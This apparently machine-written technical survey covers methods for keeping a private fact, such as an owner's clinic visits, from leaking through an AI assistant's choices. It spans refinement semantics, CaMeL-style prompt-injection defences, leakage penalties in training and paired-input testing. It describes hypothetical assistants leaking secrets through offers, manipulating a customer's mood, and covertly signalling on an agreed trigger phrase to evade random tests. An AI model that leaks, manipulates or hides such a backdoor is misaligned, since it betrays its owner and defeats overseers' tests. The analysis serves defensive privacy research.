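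#### A Shadow step

Morgan's Shadow semantics adds a third variable to a program with a visible variable v and a hidden variable h. The new variable H, the shadow, is the set of values that h could still have, given everything the observer has seen. When the program sets v to an expression E, which may involve h, H keeps only the values of h for which E gives the v he sees:

H becomes {x ∈ H : E(x) = v}

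When the program instead chooses v freely from a set that may depend on h, H keeps the values of h that would have allowed this v.

Let h be 1 if there is a clinic visit and 0 if not, and let H start as {0, 1}. The specification allows the offer v to be 9 or 10 for either value of h, so H remains {0, 1}. The leaking assistant sets v to 9 + h. If there is a visit, v is 10. Only h = 1 gives that offer, so H shrinks to {1}.

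Morgan then defines secure refinement by comparing final states. For every final state (v, h, H) of the implementation, the specification must have a final state with the same v and h and a shadow no larger than H. The leaking assistant can end in (10, 1, {1}), but the specification's only final state with that offer and secret is (10, 1, {0, 1}). Its shadow is larger, so the refinement fails.

| Program | Final states (v, h, H) | Secure refinement? |
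|---|---|---|
| Choose v from {9, 10} | (9, 0, {0, 1}), (10, 0, {0, 1}), (9, 1, {0, 1}), (10, 1, {0, 1}) | Yes |
| Set v to 9 | (9, 0, {0, 1}), (9, 1, {0, 1}) | Yes |
| Set v to 9 + h | (9, 0, {0}), (10, 1, {1}) | No |
| Choose v from {9, 9 + h} | (9, 0, {0, 1}), (9, 1, {0, 1}), (10, 1, {1}) | No |

Applied to all nine refinements of the meeting specification, the test rejects the six that reveal something and accepts the other three.

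The definition compares h as well as v, although the observer never sees h, because a later instruction might copy h into v. As a result, if a programmer securely refines one part of a program, the whole program securely refines the original, and her colleagues do not have to redo their proofs.

Morgan tests the method on the dining cryptographers, deriving the correct protocol step by step from a one-line specification. He also considers a faulty variant in which the cryptographers treat their coins as the numbers 0 and 1. Each adds one coin to her own payment bit, which is 1 if she paid, and subtracts the other coin. The total still has the right parity, so ordinary refinement allows the variant. The Shadow rules exclude it because a cryptographer who announces 2 reveals that she paid, since the two coins can contribute at most 1.

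Whether a program is judged secure can depend on how much of its execution the observer sees. The assistant described earlier tosses a hidden coin to decide which of two opposite codes to use. If it chooses between 9 + h and 10 − h in a single indivisible step, H remains {0, 1}. But if the program visibly takes one of two branches, the colleague knows which code is in use, and H shrinks to one value. Publishing a language model's reasoning could have the same effect as showing the branch.

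The Shadow records only which values are possible, not how likely they are. The strongly biased assistant has the same four final states as the specification, so it passes even though it leaks 0.53 bits. Morgan lists adding probability as a longer-term goal, and McIver and Morgan's measure of leakage in bits is another way to address this limitation.

#### Concurrent systems

In concurrent systems, other components can see intermediate steps that a comparison of final states misses. Sun and colleagues describe an operating system that counts attempts to send messages to each thread. One faulty version raises the count before checking whether the sender has permission, then lowers it again if the sender does not. The count ends at its original value, but in the meantime the recipient can see that someone tried to send a message.

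Their method therefore compares individual steps. Each implementation step must either make no change that the observer can detect or correspond to a specification step that the security policy treats the same way. The policy can allow information to flow from one thread to a second, and from the second to a third, without allowing it to flow directly from the first to the third. An assistant could use such a policy to let a calendar program send a scheduler the list of free slots, and let only the scheduler communicate with the part that writes to colleagues.

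Sun and colleagues checked their proofs by computer for message passing in ARINC 653 and for a sealed-bid auction. They found that proving security as well as correctness added little work. They assume that secrets do not influence the order in which threads run and that observers cannot see timing. Within these limits, the method is a practical way to refine a concurrent system securely.

*On Compositional Information Flow Aware Refinement* (Baumann, Dam and colleagues, 2021) and *A Case Study in Information Flow Refinement for Low Level Systems* (Guanciale, Baumann and colleagues, 2022) study refinements that add detail, and what observers can learn from them. The case study examines a separation kernel, a small operating system that isolates programs from one another. It covers refinements that add variables an observer may be able to see.

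To use any of these methods, a trainer would have to show that each change to the policy keeps the colleague at least as ignorant as before.

### Choices that must stay open

The word "or" in a specification can mean either that the developer may choose one option permanently or that the finished system must keep both.

STAIRS, a method for developing systems from diagrams of the messages they exchange, distinguishes alternatives a developer may drop, joined by "alt", from those a developer must keep, joined by "xalt". *Maintaining Information Flow Security under Refinement and Transformation* (2006) defines a general form for secrecy requirements and shows that a suitable notion of refinement preserves every requirement of this form. Seehusen, Solhaug and Stølen (2009), in *Adherence preserving refinement of trace-set properties in STAIRS*, apply the approach to information flow and to policies.

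In a simplified version, the specification is a collection of sets of traces. A developer may remove traces from any set but must leave at least one in each. Secrecy then requires that, for every trace t in these sets and every value s of the secret, the collection has a set in which every trace has the secret s and looks like t to the observer.

No refinement can break this requirement. Any trace that remains was in the original specification, so for each value of the secret the original had a set consisting entirely of suitable look-alikes for that trace. The developer has to keep at least one trace from each set, and any trace she keeps is a suitable look-alike.

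For the meeting assistant, each of the four traces is in its own set. The developer can't remove any of them, so either offer remains possible in either kind of week. If she also puts the wordings "Could you do 9:00?" and "How about 9:00?" in the same set so that she can choose between them, the specification fails the requirement, because she could keep one wording for clinic weeks and the other for the remaining weeks. She can leave choices open only about things the colleague can't see, such as where the assistant stores its records.

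The drawback is that the system must remain random, which rules out "always 9:00" even though it is safe. Keeping an offer possible also doesn't determine how often the assistant makes it, so a trainer would have to set a minimum probability for each offer in each kind of week. If visits occur in half of all weeks, a minimum of 10% allows the strongly biased assistant, which leaks 0.53 bits. A minimum of 40% limits the leakage to 0.03 bits.

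### Keeping the secret from whatever makes the choice

All the methods described so far constrain choices made by a system that may have access to the secret. Developers of language-model agents increasingly restrict the model's access to information instead. They do this mainly to defend against prompt injection, but the same designs can keep a clinic visit secret.

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues describe one such design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which cannot use any tools, extracts information from emails and documents when the program calls it. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before the program sends an email or takes any other action, the interpreter checks these records against a security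 policy.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents under attack, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The restriction lowered the completion rate by seven points on these tasks. The drop would be larger for work in which the agent has to read a document before it can decide what to do next.

Fides, the agent in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also labels data, but lets the planning model react to what its tools return. Fides can store a result in a variable that the planning model does not read. The planning model can then have an isolated model answer a question about the variable in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information about the result. If the planning model read a secret directly, everything it wrote afterward would have to be labelled secret, because nobody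 can tell which words the secret influenced.

In both designs, ordinary code enforces the policy, so the guarantee does not depend on whether the model recognises an attack. But tracking where values come from can miss cases where a private value affects an action without being copied into it. Debenedetti and colleagues discuss a program in which a private value determines how many times a visible action is repeated. CaMeL has a stricter mode that also labels whatever happens inside such a loop or branch as dependent on that value. These labels would also cover a program that offers 10:00 if it finds a clinic entry and 9:00 otherwise.

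For the meeting assistant, a small calendar program could report only whether 9:00 and 10:00 are free. The model that chooses the offer would see only this report and the colleague's request. If clinic visits never affect those two slots, and nothing else in the model's input or weights depends on the visits, its offers reveal nothing about them. But the assistant could no longer leave its owner time to travel from the clinic unless the calendar program marked that time as busy.

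The colleague must not be able to choose what the calendar program reports. Otherwise, he could put a question about the clinic in his request and have the program release the answer as an innocent-looking yes or no. The relevant requirement is robust declassification, under which an attacker may learn what the system releases on purpose but must not be able to learn more by changing the attack. Meyers notes that checking it takes four traces, while noninterference takes two, because it compares two values of the secret under each of two attacks.

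A trainer who uses this style has to give the model the same restricted input in training and in use, and block every other route to the calendar, but she does not have to enforce anything about the weights.

### What carries over to a neural network

The refinement methods that depend on proofs don't carry over to training. Mantel's operations change a list of transitions and use a relation that shows which states must stay alike. A gradient update changes many weights at once, and these affect the offers in both kinds of week by different amounts. Nobody has a list of the affected situations or a proof that the observer can't tell them apart. Sun and colleagues match each step of an implementation with a step of the specification, but the multiplications inside a network don't correspond to steps of a specification. O'Neill and colleagues can check a program's text with a few typing rules,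 but these can't be applied to a table of weights.

Testing the finished policy with the Shadow rules would not help much either. Since a language model could give almost any reply, its shadow would rarely shrink, however much the model leaked.

However, something like Mantel's operations can be applied to the policy's outputs. Suppose the developer runs the network twice, once with a clinic visit in the calendar and once without, and averages the probabilities. The average is the same in both kinds of week, so the resulting policy is secret-blind whatever the weights are. An offer remains possible if either run allows it, as in the operation that never removes behaviour from only one kind of week. If the developer instead multiplies the probabilities and rescales them, an offer remains possible only if both runs allow it, as in the operation that removes behaviour from both. Either method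 needs one run for each value of the secret, with inputs that differ only in the secret. This is easy for a yes-or-no secret in one calendar field, but not for a medical history spread over a thousand emails.

A developer can also have ordinary code make the open choice instead of the network. The code could pick 9:00 or 10:00 at random, and the network would write the message around that time. Further training cannot change how the code picks, so the probabilities stay fixed and both options stay open at run time, as STAIRS requires. But the network still chooses the wording, which can reveal the visit just as well as the time can. To prevent that, the developer would need a fixed template or a network that never sees the calendar.

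Of the five styles, only restricting the inputs requires no knowledge of what the network has learned. The restricted input limits how much the network can leak, and that limit holds after any amount of further training, provided the weights carry no information about the secret. The protection depends on how well the restriction excludes such information, and its main weakness is proxies, which are permitted inputs that correlate with the secret.

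Labels follow data through a system, so they identify a proxy that the system computed from the secret, but not one that arrives from outside. For example, the owner's taxi booking enters the system as a message from the taxi company, so an agent that tracks every value perfectly will still treat it as ordinary data.

A list of free slots can also be a proxy. Suppose visits take place at 11:00 in half of all weeks, and 11:00 is also busy in a fifth of the other weeks. A model that receives the full list of free slots, without the reasons other slots are busy, then has 0.61 bits of information about whether there is a visit. It could reveal all of this information by offering 10:00 when 11:00 is busy and 9:00 when it is free. A rule such as "keep meetings close together" would have this effect even though it doesn't mention the clinic. Having the calendar program report only on 9:00 and 10:00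 removes this leak.

Checking each field separately is not enough, because fields can reveal a secret in combination. Suppose the calendar program hides private entries, but reports six appointments for the week and lists only five. Comparing the total with the list reveals a hidden appointment. The developer therefore has to consider everything the model receives, including what it remembers from earlier conversations.

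The weights can also encode the secret. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on ratings from an owner whose chronic illness makes early mornings hard. She rates 10:00 offers more highly, so the assistant learns to prefer them. Neither its training data nor its later inputs mention her health, but a colleague who knows how its offers changed has evidence of the illness. Restricting the inputs doesn't remove this information from the weights, so the developer would also have to keep ratings that depend on the secret out of the training data, or limit how far they can change the policy.

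## Putting the secrecy requirement into training

Withholding the secret works only when the assistant can do the task without it. If the assistant has to read the calendar, the developer can instead try to discourage leaks through training. The obvious way is to reduce the reward whenever an offer reveals a visit, but whether a 10:00 offer reveals one depends on what the assistant offers in other weeks.

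### Why an ordinary reward cannot express secrecy

An ordinary reward assigns a number to each offer in each kind of week. Let r(v, 10) be the reward for offering 10:00 in a week with a visit, r(n, 9) the reward for offering 9:00 in a week without one, and so on. Suppose half of all weeks have a visit. "Always 9:00" and "always 10:00" both keep the secret, so the developer wants both to earn the maximum, M:

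r(n, 9) + r(v, 9) = r(n, 10) + r(v, 10) = M

One leaking assistant earns r(n, 9) + r(v, 10), and the one with the opposite code earns r(n, 10) + r(v, 9). Together they earn 2M, and neither can earn more than M, so each earns exactly M. Any reward that makes both safe assistants optimal therefore makes both leaking assistants optimal too. The developer could give 9:00 a higher reward, but that would remove the choice of time instead of protecting it.

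A mixture of policies earns the average of its members' rewards, but it can leak less than any of them, as the hidden coin example showed. Cundy and Ermon accordingly describe leakage, unlike reward, as depending on the distribution of behaviour. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025) similarly note that the observer's uncertainty generally can't be written as a sum of costs over steps. They mention an exception in earlier work, where the uncertainty does split this way when the observer also sees the controller's inputs and wants to reconstruct the system's whole path.

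### Penalising what the actions reveal

Cundy and Ermon keep the ordinary reward and add a limit on leakage. At each step t, the mutual information between the secret and the action must stay below a threshold ε. They turn the limit into a penalty, so that training maximises

expected reward − Σ λₜ (I(Sₜ; Oₜ) − ε)

and adjusts the weights λₜ until the limit holds.

Improving a policy by gradient steps requires calculating how much each action contributes to the leakage. The contribution of output o when the secret is s is log₂ (p(s|o) / p(s)), which compares the observer's belief in the true secret before and after seeing the output. For the strongly biased assistant, which offers 10:00 in 90% of clinic weeks and 10% of other weeks, a 10:00 offer in a clinic week contributes 0.85 bits. A 9:00 offer in a clinic week contributes −2.32 bits because it misleads the colleague. If training reduces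 the bias to 55% and 45%, the contribution of the 10:00 offer falls to 0.14 bits, and at an even split it is zero. Training can therefore treat the penalty like a reward, but has to recalculate it whenever the policy changes.

In realistic problems nobody can calculate p(s|o) exactly, so a second network, the discriminator, learns to guess the secret from the action. The algorithm alternates between improving the discriminator and the policy. It also needs a model of the environment, because an early action can change how much later actions reveal.

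In Cundy and Ermon's first experiment, an assistant connects its owner to websites ten times, each time through one of four mirrors, which are servers with copies of the sites. The fastest mirror is the one that matches the owner's internet address, so the choice of mirror reveals the address. The assistant can also use a step to buy a VPN, a service that hides the address. That step earns no reward, but afterwards every mirror earns a reward of 0.9.

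Without the penalty, the policy always chose the matching mirror and leaked 1.38 nats per action, almost all of the 1.39 nats (two bits) in the secret. With the penalty, it bought the VPN first and then used the same mirror every time. The leakage fell to 0.0047 nats, and the total reward was 8.1, the most a policy can earn without revealing the address. The unconstrained policy earns more than 0.9 at every step, so privacy reduced the total reward by at least 0.9. A differentially private learning method, which protects privacy by adding noise, leaked more and earned less. At its highest noise level, it leaked 0.11 nats and earned 7.5.

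In the second experiment, a policy had to keep a drifting particle near a point without revealing one of its coordinates. The discriminator modelled the coordinate as following a bell curve, and its estimate of the leakage fell to zero. A more flexible estimate showed leakage rising again late in each run, when the true distribution no longer had that shape. If the distribution of the secret is known, an imperfect discriminator understates the leakage on average, and training pushes the policy towards leaks that the discriminator misses.

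The limit also covers only one action at a time. An observer who sees all ten actions may learn more by combining them, as the colleague did with many slightly biased offers. Cundy and Ermon propose another penalty for an observer who sees every action and all the non-secret information. It doesn't require a model of the environment, but it can be much stricter than necessary if the actual observer sees less.

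Taherisadr, Stavroulakis and Elmalaki (2023), in *adaPARL*, apply the idea to devices that adapt to people, such as a thermostat that responds to what its owner is doing. The observer is an eavesdropper on a cloud server who sees only the sequence of adjustments. While the mutual information I between the person's state and the device's actions is below a threshold, the device earns its normal reward R. Above the threshold it earns

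(1 − ζ) R − ζ I

where ζ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of privacy. The threshold adapts to each person, because people's habits differ and change. In a simulated smart home, the method reduced leakage by 23% on average and improved usefulness by 57% over the baseline. In a virtual-reality classroom, it brought leakage down to 44% before usefulness had dropped by 15%.

This formula deducts the leakage, I, directly from the reward. Because I is an average over the device's behaviour, the deduction at any given moment is nearly the same whichever action the device takes. It therefore gives much less guidance about which actions to avoid than Cundy and Ermon's separate contributions do.

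### Maximising the observer's uncertainty

Shi and colleagues reverse the priorities. Their policy maximises the observer's remaining uncertainty about the secret, provided that the expected reward stays above a threshold ζ:

maximise H(Z | Y) subject to V ≥ ζ

Here Z is the secret, Y is everything the observer sees and V is the expected total reward. The observer knows the policy and the environment but sees only noisy sensor readings. Researchers call this kind of secrecy opacity. Its traditional definition requires only that some non-secret run could have produced the same readings, even if the secret run was 99 times as likely.

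To find the gradient of H, the algorithm treats the whole system as a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random and produces visible readings. For each reading o it builds a matrix A_o. The entry for states i and j is the probability that the system produces o in state j and then moves to state i. If μ lists the probabilities of the starting states, the probability of a sequence of readings is

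P(o₀, …, o_T) = 1ᵀ A_{o_T} ⋯ A_{o₀} μ

where 1ᵀ adds up the entries of the result. Only the movement probabilities depend on the policy, so ordinary calculus gives the gradient of this product and of the uncertainty. There are usually too many sequences to list, so the algorithm samples some of them. It raises the uncertainty and adjusts a penalty for falling below the reward threshold. Shi and colleagues prove that this converges, but possibly only to a local optimum.

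#### When memory helps

In the paper's smallest example, a robot starts in a room with no sensor and makes two moves. At each move it can wait or leave. If it leaves, it goes at random to room 1 or room 2 and stays there. Each of these rooms has a sensor that detects the robot with probability 1/2 at each step. The secret is whether the robot ends in room 1.

One plan is to wait once and then leave, which gives the sensor only one chance to notice the robot. Half the time the observer sees nothing and considers the two rooms equally likely, so on average 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain. A policy without memory cannot follow this plan, because the starting room looks the same at both moves. It has to leave with the same probability at each move, and by Shi and colleagues' formula it can preserve at most about 0.41 bits of uncertainty.

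Memory can protect the meeting assistant's owner too. If the slightly biased assistant draws a new time every week, a colleague who watches for long enough learns whether she has a chronic illness. If it draws once, remembers that time and keeps offering it, he never learns more than 0.007 bits.

#### Results and costs

In a larger test, a robot moved around a grid with five sensors and had to collect a reward of at least 0.3. The trained policy earned 0.313 and left the observer with 0.888 of a possible 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the robot had ended in a secret cell. Hiding which of three cells the robot had started from was harder because the robot could not reach its goal without passing sensors, and the observer was left with only 1.01 of a possible 1.58 bits of uncertainty.

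In a third test, the secret was the robot's progress on a task. An observer making the best possible guess was wrong 38% of the time. Against policies trained simply to act more randomly, the observer was wrong only about 20% of the time, because that objective doesn't take the sensors into account. To keep its progress secret, the robot had to give up a goal worth 1 per visit, where the observer could see the robot clearly, for one worth 0.1.

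Maximising uncertainty and minimising leakage are different objectives when the policy can change the secret. A robot that always ends in the secret cell leaks nothing to an observer who knows the policy, because he already knew where it would end, but he also has no uncertainty. The clinic visit does not depend on the assistant, so the two objectives coincide there.

The observer's knowledge of the policy also matters. Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, protect the policy itself from an observer who doesn't know it. By their measure, a fixed choice is the worst, because a single observation gives it away, and an even split is the best. "Always 9:00" would score very badly, although it reveals nothing about the clinic. The unpredictability of a policy is therefore a poor measure of how well it protects a secret.

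### Training towards a formula over several runs

A developer who has written the secrecy requirement as a formula may want to train on it directly. *HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) does this for formulas that begin with "for all runs" and "there exists a run". In its introductory example, a firefighter has to put out fires and a medic has to rescue people. For every path the firefighter takes, there must be a path for the medic that reaches the victims, stays within two cells of the firefighter and avoids cells that are still burning.

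The method first replaces "there exists a run" with a function that takes the earlier runs and returns a suitable one, a standard move in logic called Skolemization. A network learns this function as a second policy. The method then replaces true and false with a number called robustness, which measures how far the runs are from breaking the formula. For the rule about staying within two cells, robustness is three minus the largest distance between the agents, so it is 1 if that distance is two cells and −2 if it is five. Finally, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains both policies with robustness as the reward.

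Hsu and colleagues compared the method with a shield on four maps where two agents had to reach their goals without colliding. On one map, agents trained with the method needed 7.6 steps on average, compared with 17.4 for shielded agents, and on another they needed 11.9, compared with 75.2. But they averaged 0.25 and 0.53 collisions on these maps, while the shielded agents never collided. On the other two maps, there were no collisions with either method. Rewarding robustness therefore makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

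#### Where the covering run comes from

None of Hsu and colleagues' case studies concerns secrecy, which raises a problem that the firefighter example does not. In that example, the firefighter's and medic's policies are both deployed. The secrecy formula requires that for every run with a clinic visit there is a run without one that has the same offer. If a separate policy produces this second run, it can copy the first policy's offer. When the leaking assistant offers 10:00 in a clinic week, the second policy offers 10:00 in a week without a visit, and the formula holds. But the developer deploys only the leaking assistant, which never offers 10:00 in a week without a visit.

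According to *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Yin, 2026), any behaviour of the uncontrolled system can serve as cover for a secret run if the observer does not know how the controller works. If the observer does know, the covering run must be one that the controlled system can produce. This makes training harder, because the controller being designed determines which covering runs exist. Even checking a finished system is generally PSPACE-hard, which means that no known method is efficient for all large systems.

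*Hyperproperties for Robotics* (2019) provides the weaker kind of cover. Its formula for one form of opacity requires two paths that look the same to the observer but come from different strategies. A robot that always followed one of these strategies would have no cover against someone who knew which one it was.

*Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that plans a robot's route so that an observer cannot tell too early which of three targets it is heading for. The algorithm proposes a route, searches for a possible movement that breaks the formula for this requirement, adds it to a list and plans again until the search finds none. The result can be a proof for the modelled robot, but the target is hidden by other movements that the robot is physically able to make. An observer who knows that the planner always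 prefers short routes could rule some of them out.

A developer can avoid the problem in two ways. She can replace "there exists" with "for all", requiring the same offer in any two runs that differ only in the visit, and produce both runs with the same network. Or she can deploy both policies, so that in weeks without a visit, the assistant works out what the first policy would have offered if there had been a visit and makes that offer. The second policy's runs then actually occur, and the colleague sees the same offers in both kinds of week.

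Bonnah, Nguyen and Hoque (2025), in *Hyperproperty-Constrained Secure Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to training on a secrecy formula. They express opacity as a constraint in a logic with time windows and train a pickup-and-delivery robot to satisfy it. Their method did better than two standard learning algorithms. *HyPOLE*, presented in 2026, extends training on such formulas to teams whose members each see only part of the environment.

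### A default policy that cannot see the secret

*Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) presents a method meant to speed up learning, but the method also limits leakage. As in the usual training of language models, it penalizes the policy for its KL divergence from another policy. Here the other policy, called the default, receives only part of the input and learns alongside the main one. For a simulated walking robot, the default might receive the positions of the joints but not the destination. It therefore learns how to walk in general, and the main policy departs from it only when the destination makes that worthwhile. The method made learning significantly faster on some tasks.

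The algorithm alternates between two updates. The default learns to imitate the main policy without the hidden information, so it approaches the main policy's average behaviour. The main policy then maximises its reward minus the penalty. Galashov and colleagues show that the penalty is at least the mutual information between the hidden information and the action, given the default's input. The two are equal when the default has learned the average exactly.

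For the meeting assistant, the default would be given the colleague's request and the free slots but not the clinic entry. Suppose the base model offers 10:00 in 90% of clinic weeks and 10% of others, and the reward is the same for either time. An ordinary penalty for moving away from the base model would preserve this bias. But the default learns an even split, so the main policy can avoid the penalty by offering the two times with equal probability every week. When rewards are equal, the method therefore favours secrecy, because any difference between the two kinds of week is penalised.

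A developer who wants to preserve the base model's other skills may keep both penalties. With equal weights, the odds in clinic weeks fall from 9:1 to 3:1, and the leakage falls from 0.53 to 0.19 bits. A reward that favours different offers will also leave some dependence, the amount of which varies with the strength of the penalty.

The main weakness is proxies for the secret. If the default policy can see the owner's taxi bookings, it can learn to base its choices on them just as the main policy does. The penalty is then zero, but the colleague still learns about the visits.

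### Equal answers to inputs that should not differ

The methods so far measure what an observer could infer. A developer can also specify which differences between inputs should have no effect and train the model to ignore them. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) do this for language models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They take a plain prompt and add something that should not change the answer, such as the user's own opinion or a story meant to trick the model into giving harmful help. They then train the model to answer the altered prompt as it answers the plain one. Another version trains the model's internal activations to match instead of its answers.

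The developer would record the meeting assistant's offers for a calendar without a clinic visit, then train it to make the same offers when the calendar contains a visit. If the visit is at 9:00, the calendar without the visit must have some other appointment at 9:00. Otherwise the assistant would learn to offer a slot that isn't free.

This requirement applies to all pairs of inputs, so refinement preserves it, and the developer does not have to estimate how often visits occur. She can still limit leakage, because if the KL divergence between the assistant's distributions of offers is at most d for any two values of the secret, the leakage is at most d, however common each value is. But training enforces the requirement only on the pairs it uses, and the developer has to think of the relevant differences between inputs. A model that has learned to ignore an entry labelled "clinic" may still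 react to one labelled "Dr Patel".

### Removing the incentive to change a person

The sales assistant that takes advantage of a lonely customer could also earn more by making her lonelier. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, deal with parts of the world that an AI system should not try to influence, such as a user's political views. They change the objective so that the system gets no credit for results it achieves by influencing them.

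Suppose a friendly sales message leaves the customer's mood unchanged and sells the product 20% of the time. An alarming message makes her anxious and sells the product 50% of the time, but would sell it only 15% of the time if her mood stayed the same. Ordinary training favours the alarming message. The modified objective scores each message as if her mood were what it would have been without the system's influence, so the friendly message scores 20%, the alarming one scores 15%, and training favours the friendly one.

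To calculate the 15%, which a sales record does not contain, the developer needs a causal model of how messages affect mood and how mood affects purchases. The system may also make the customer anxious by accident, since the objective removes only the reason to do it on purpose. It may still exploit anxiety she already had, because holding her mood fixed does not stop the system from responding to it. To prevent that, the developer would have to combine this method with one that makes recommendations independent of her mood.

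### Learning which disclosures fit the context

Developers can't list in advance every secret that might come up in everyday conversation. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the situation. For example, a patient may tell a doctor about an illness, but the doctor may not tell the patient's employer. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains language models to reason about these norms before they reply. The reward rises when the reply includes details the task requires and falls when it includes details that are inappropriate to share in that context.

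This would teach an assistant not to write "she is at the clinic on Tuesday", which may well be the more common failure. But the reward is based on one reply at a time, and an offer of 10:00 contains no unsuitable detail, so the assistant that leaks the secret through its choice of reply would still get the full reward. Preventing that leak requires one of the other methods.

### What the methods require and cost

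| Method | What the developer must name | What she gets | Cost in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual-information penalty | The secret and what the observer sees | An estimate that tends to be too low | At least 0.9 in the VPN task, leaving 8.1 |
| Maximum uncertainty | The secret, the sensors and a model of the environment | Exact figures in small models | Up to the threshold she sets |
| Formula over several runs | The formula and the source of each run | A better chance of meeting the formula | Depends on the formula |
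| Blind default policy | The inputs the default may see | An upper estimate of leakage beyond those inputs | Depends on the penalty's strength |
| Consistency training | The differences that should not matter | Similar answers on the trained pairs | Whatever the differences were worth |
| Path-specific objective | The protected state and a causal model | No incentive to change that state, if the model is right | Gains made by changing it |
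| Contextual integrity | Examples of suitable and unsuitable details | Better judgement about single replies | Useful details that the model wrongly withholds |

None of these methods guarantees that a large network will keep a secret. The proofs concern idealised policies, small models or the objective itself, and training may fall short of the objective. Two of the estimates can still be useful together because they err in opposite directions. A discriminator tends to understate leakage, while the divergence from any secret-blind policy overstates it unless that policy matches the average. If the discriminator gives 0.02 bits and the divergence gives 0.05, the true leakage probably lies between them, apart from sampling error.

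### Testing the finished policy on paired inputs

Whichever method she uses, the developer can test the trained policy by running it on pairs of inputs that differ only in the secret. For the meeting assistant, she takes a realistic calendar and request, makes one version with a clinic visit and one without, and compares the offers. She doesn't need access to the weights, and a clear difference is direct evidence that the offers depend on the secret.

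Both calendars have to be believable as a whole. If she deletes the clinic entry but leaves the taxi booking, the test will miss an assistant that responds to the booking. She also needs control pairs that differ in something harmless, such as the title of a lunch appointment. Priest's study of financial complaints found that incidental wording changed some decisions, so a few differences in the assistant's decisions between calendars don't prove that the clinic was the cause.

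If the policy chooses at random, comparing one offer for each calendar proves little. Some systems let the developer read the probability of each offer, but a long reply has too many possible wordings to compare them all, so she has to sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between probabilities of 45% and 55% at the standard 5% significance level, she needs about 390 offers for each calendar. If the probabilities are 49.5% and 50.5%, she needs about 39,000 for each.

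She can also run the assistant on both calendars with the same random numbers and compare its offers. This exposes the assistant that uses a hidden coin to choose between two opposite codes. That assistant looks harmless if she counts only how often each offer appears. A difference shows that the secret influences the choice, but an observer without the random numbers may still be unable to learn anything about the secret.

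Suppose the policy is deterministic and 300 randomly chosen pairs show no difference. The developer can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all such pairs would show one, because if 1% did, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 pairs, none showing a difference.

A complete check would have to cover every input. A week with 40 one-hour slots, each free or busy, has about 1.1 trillion possible calendars, even without counting variations in names or the wording of the request. The 1% limit also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. An assistant that signals clinic visits only when the request contains an agreed phrase would pass almost any random test, and the colleague who knows the phrase could use it every week.
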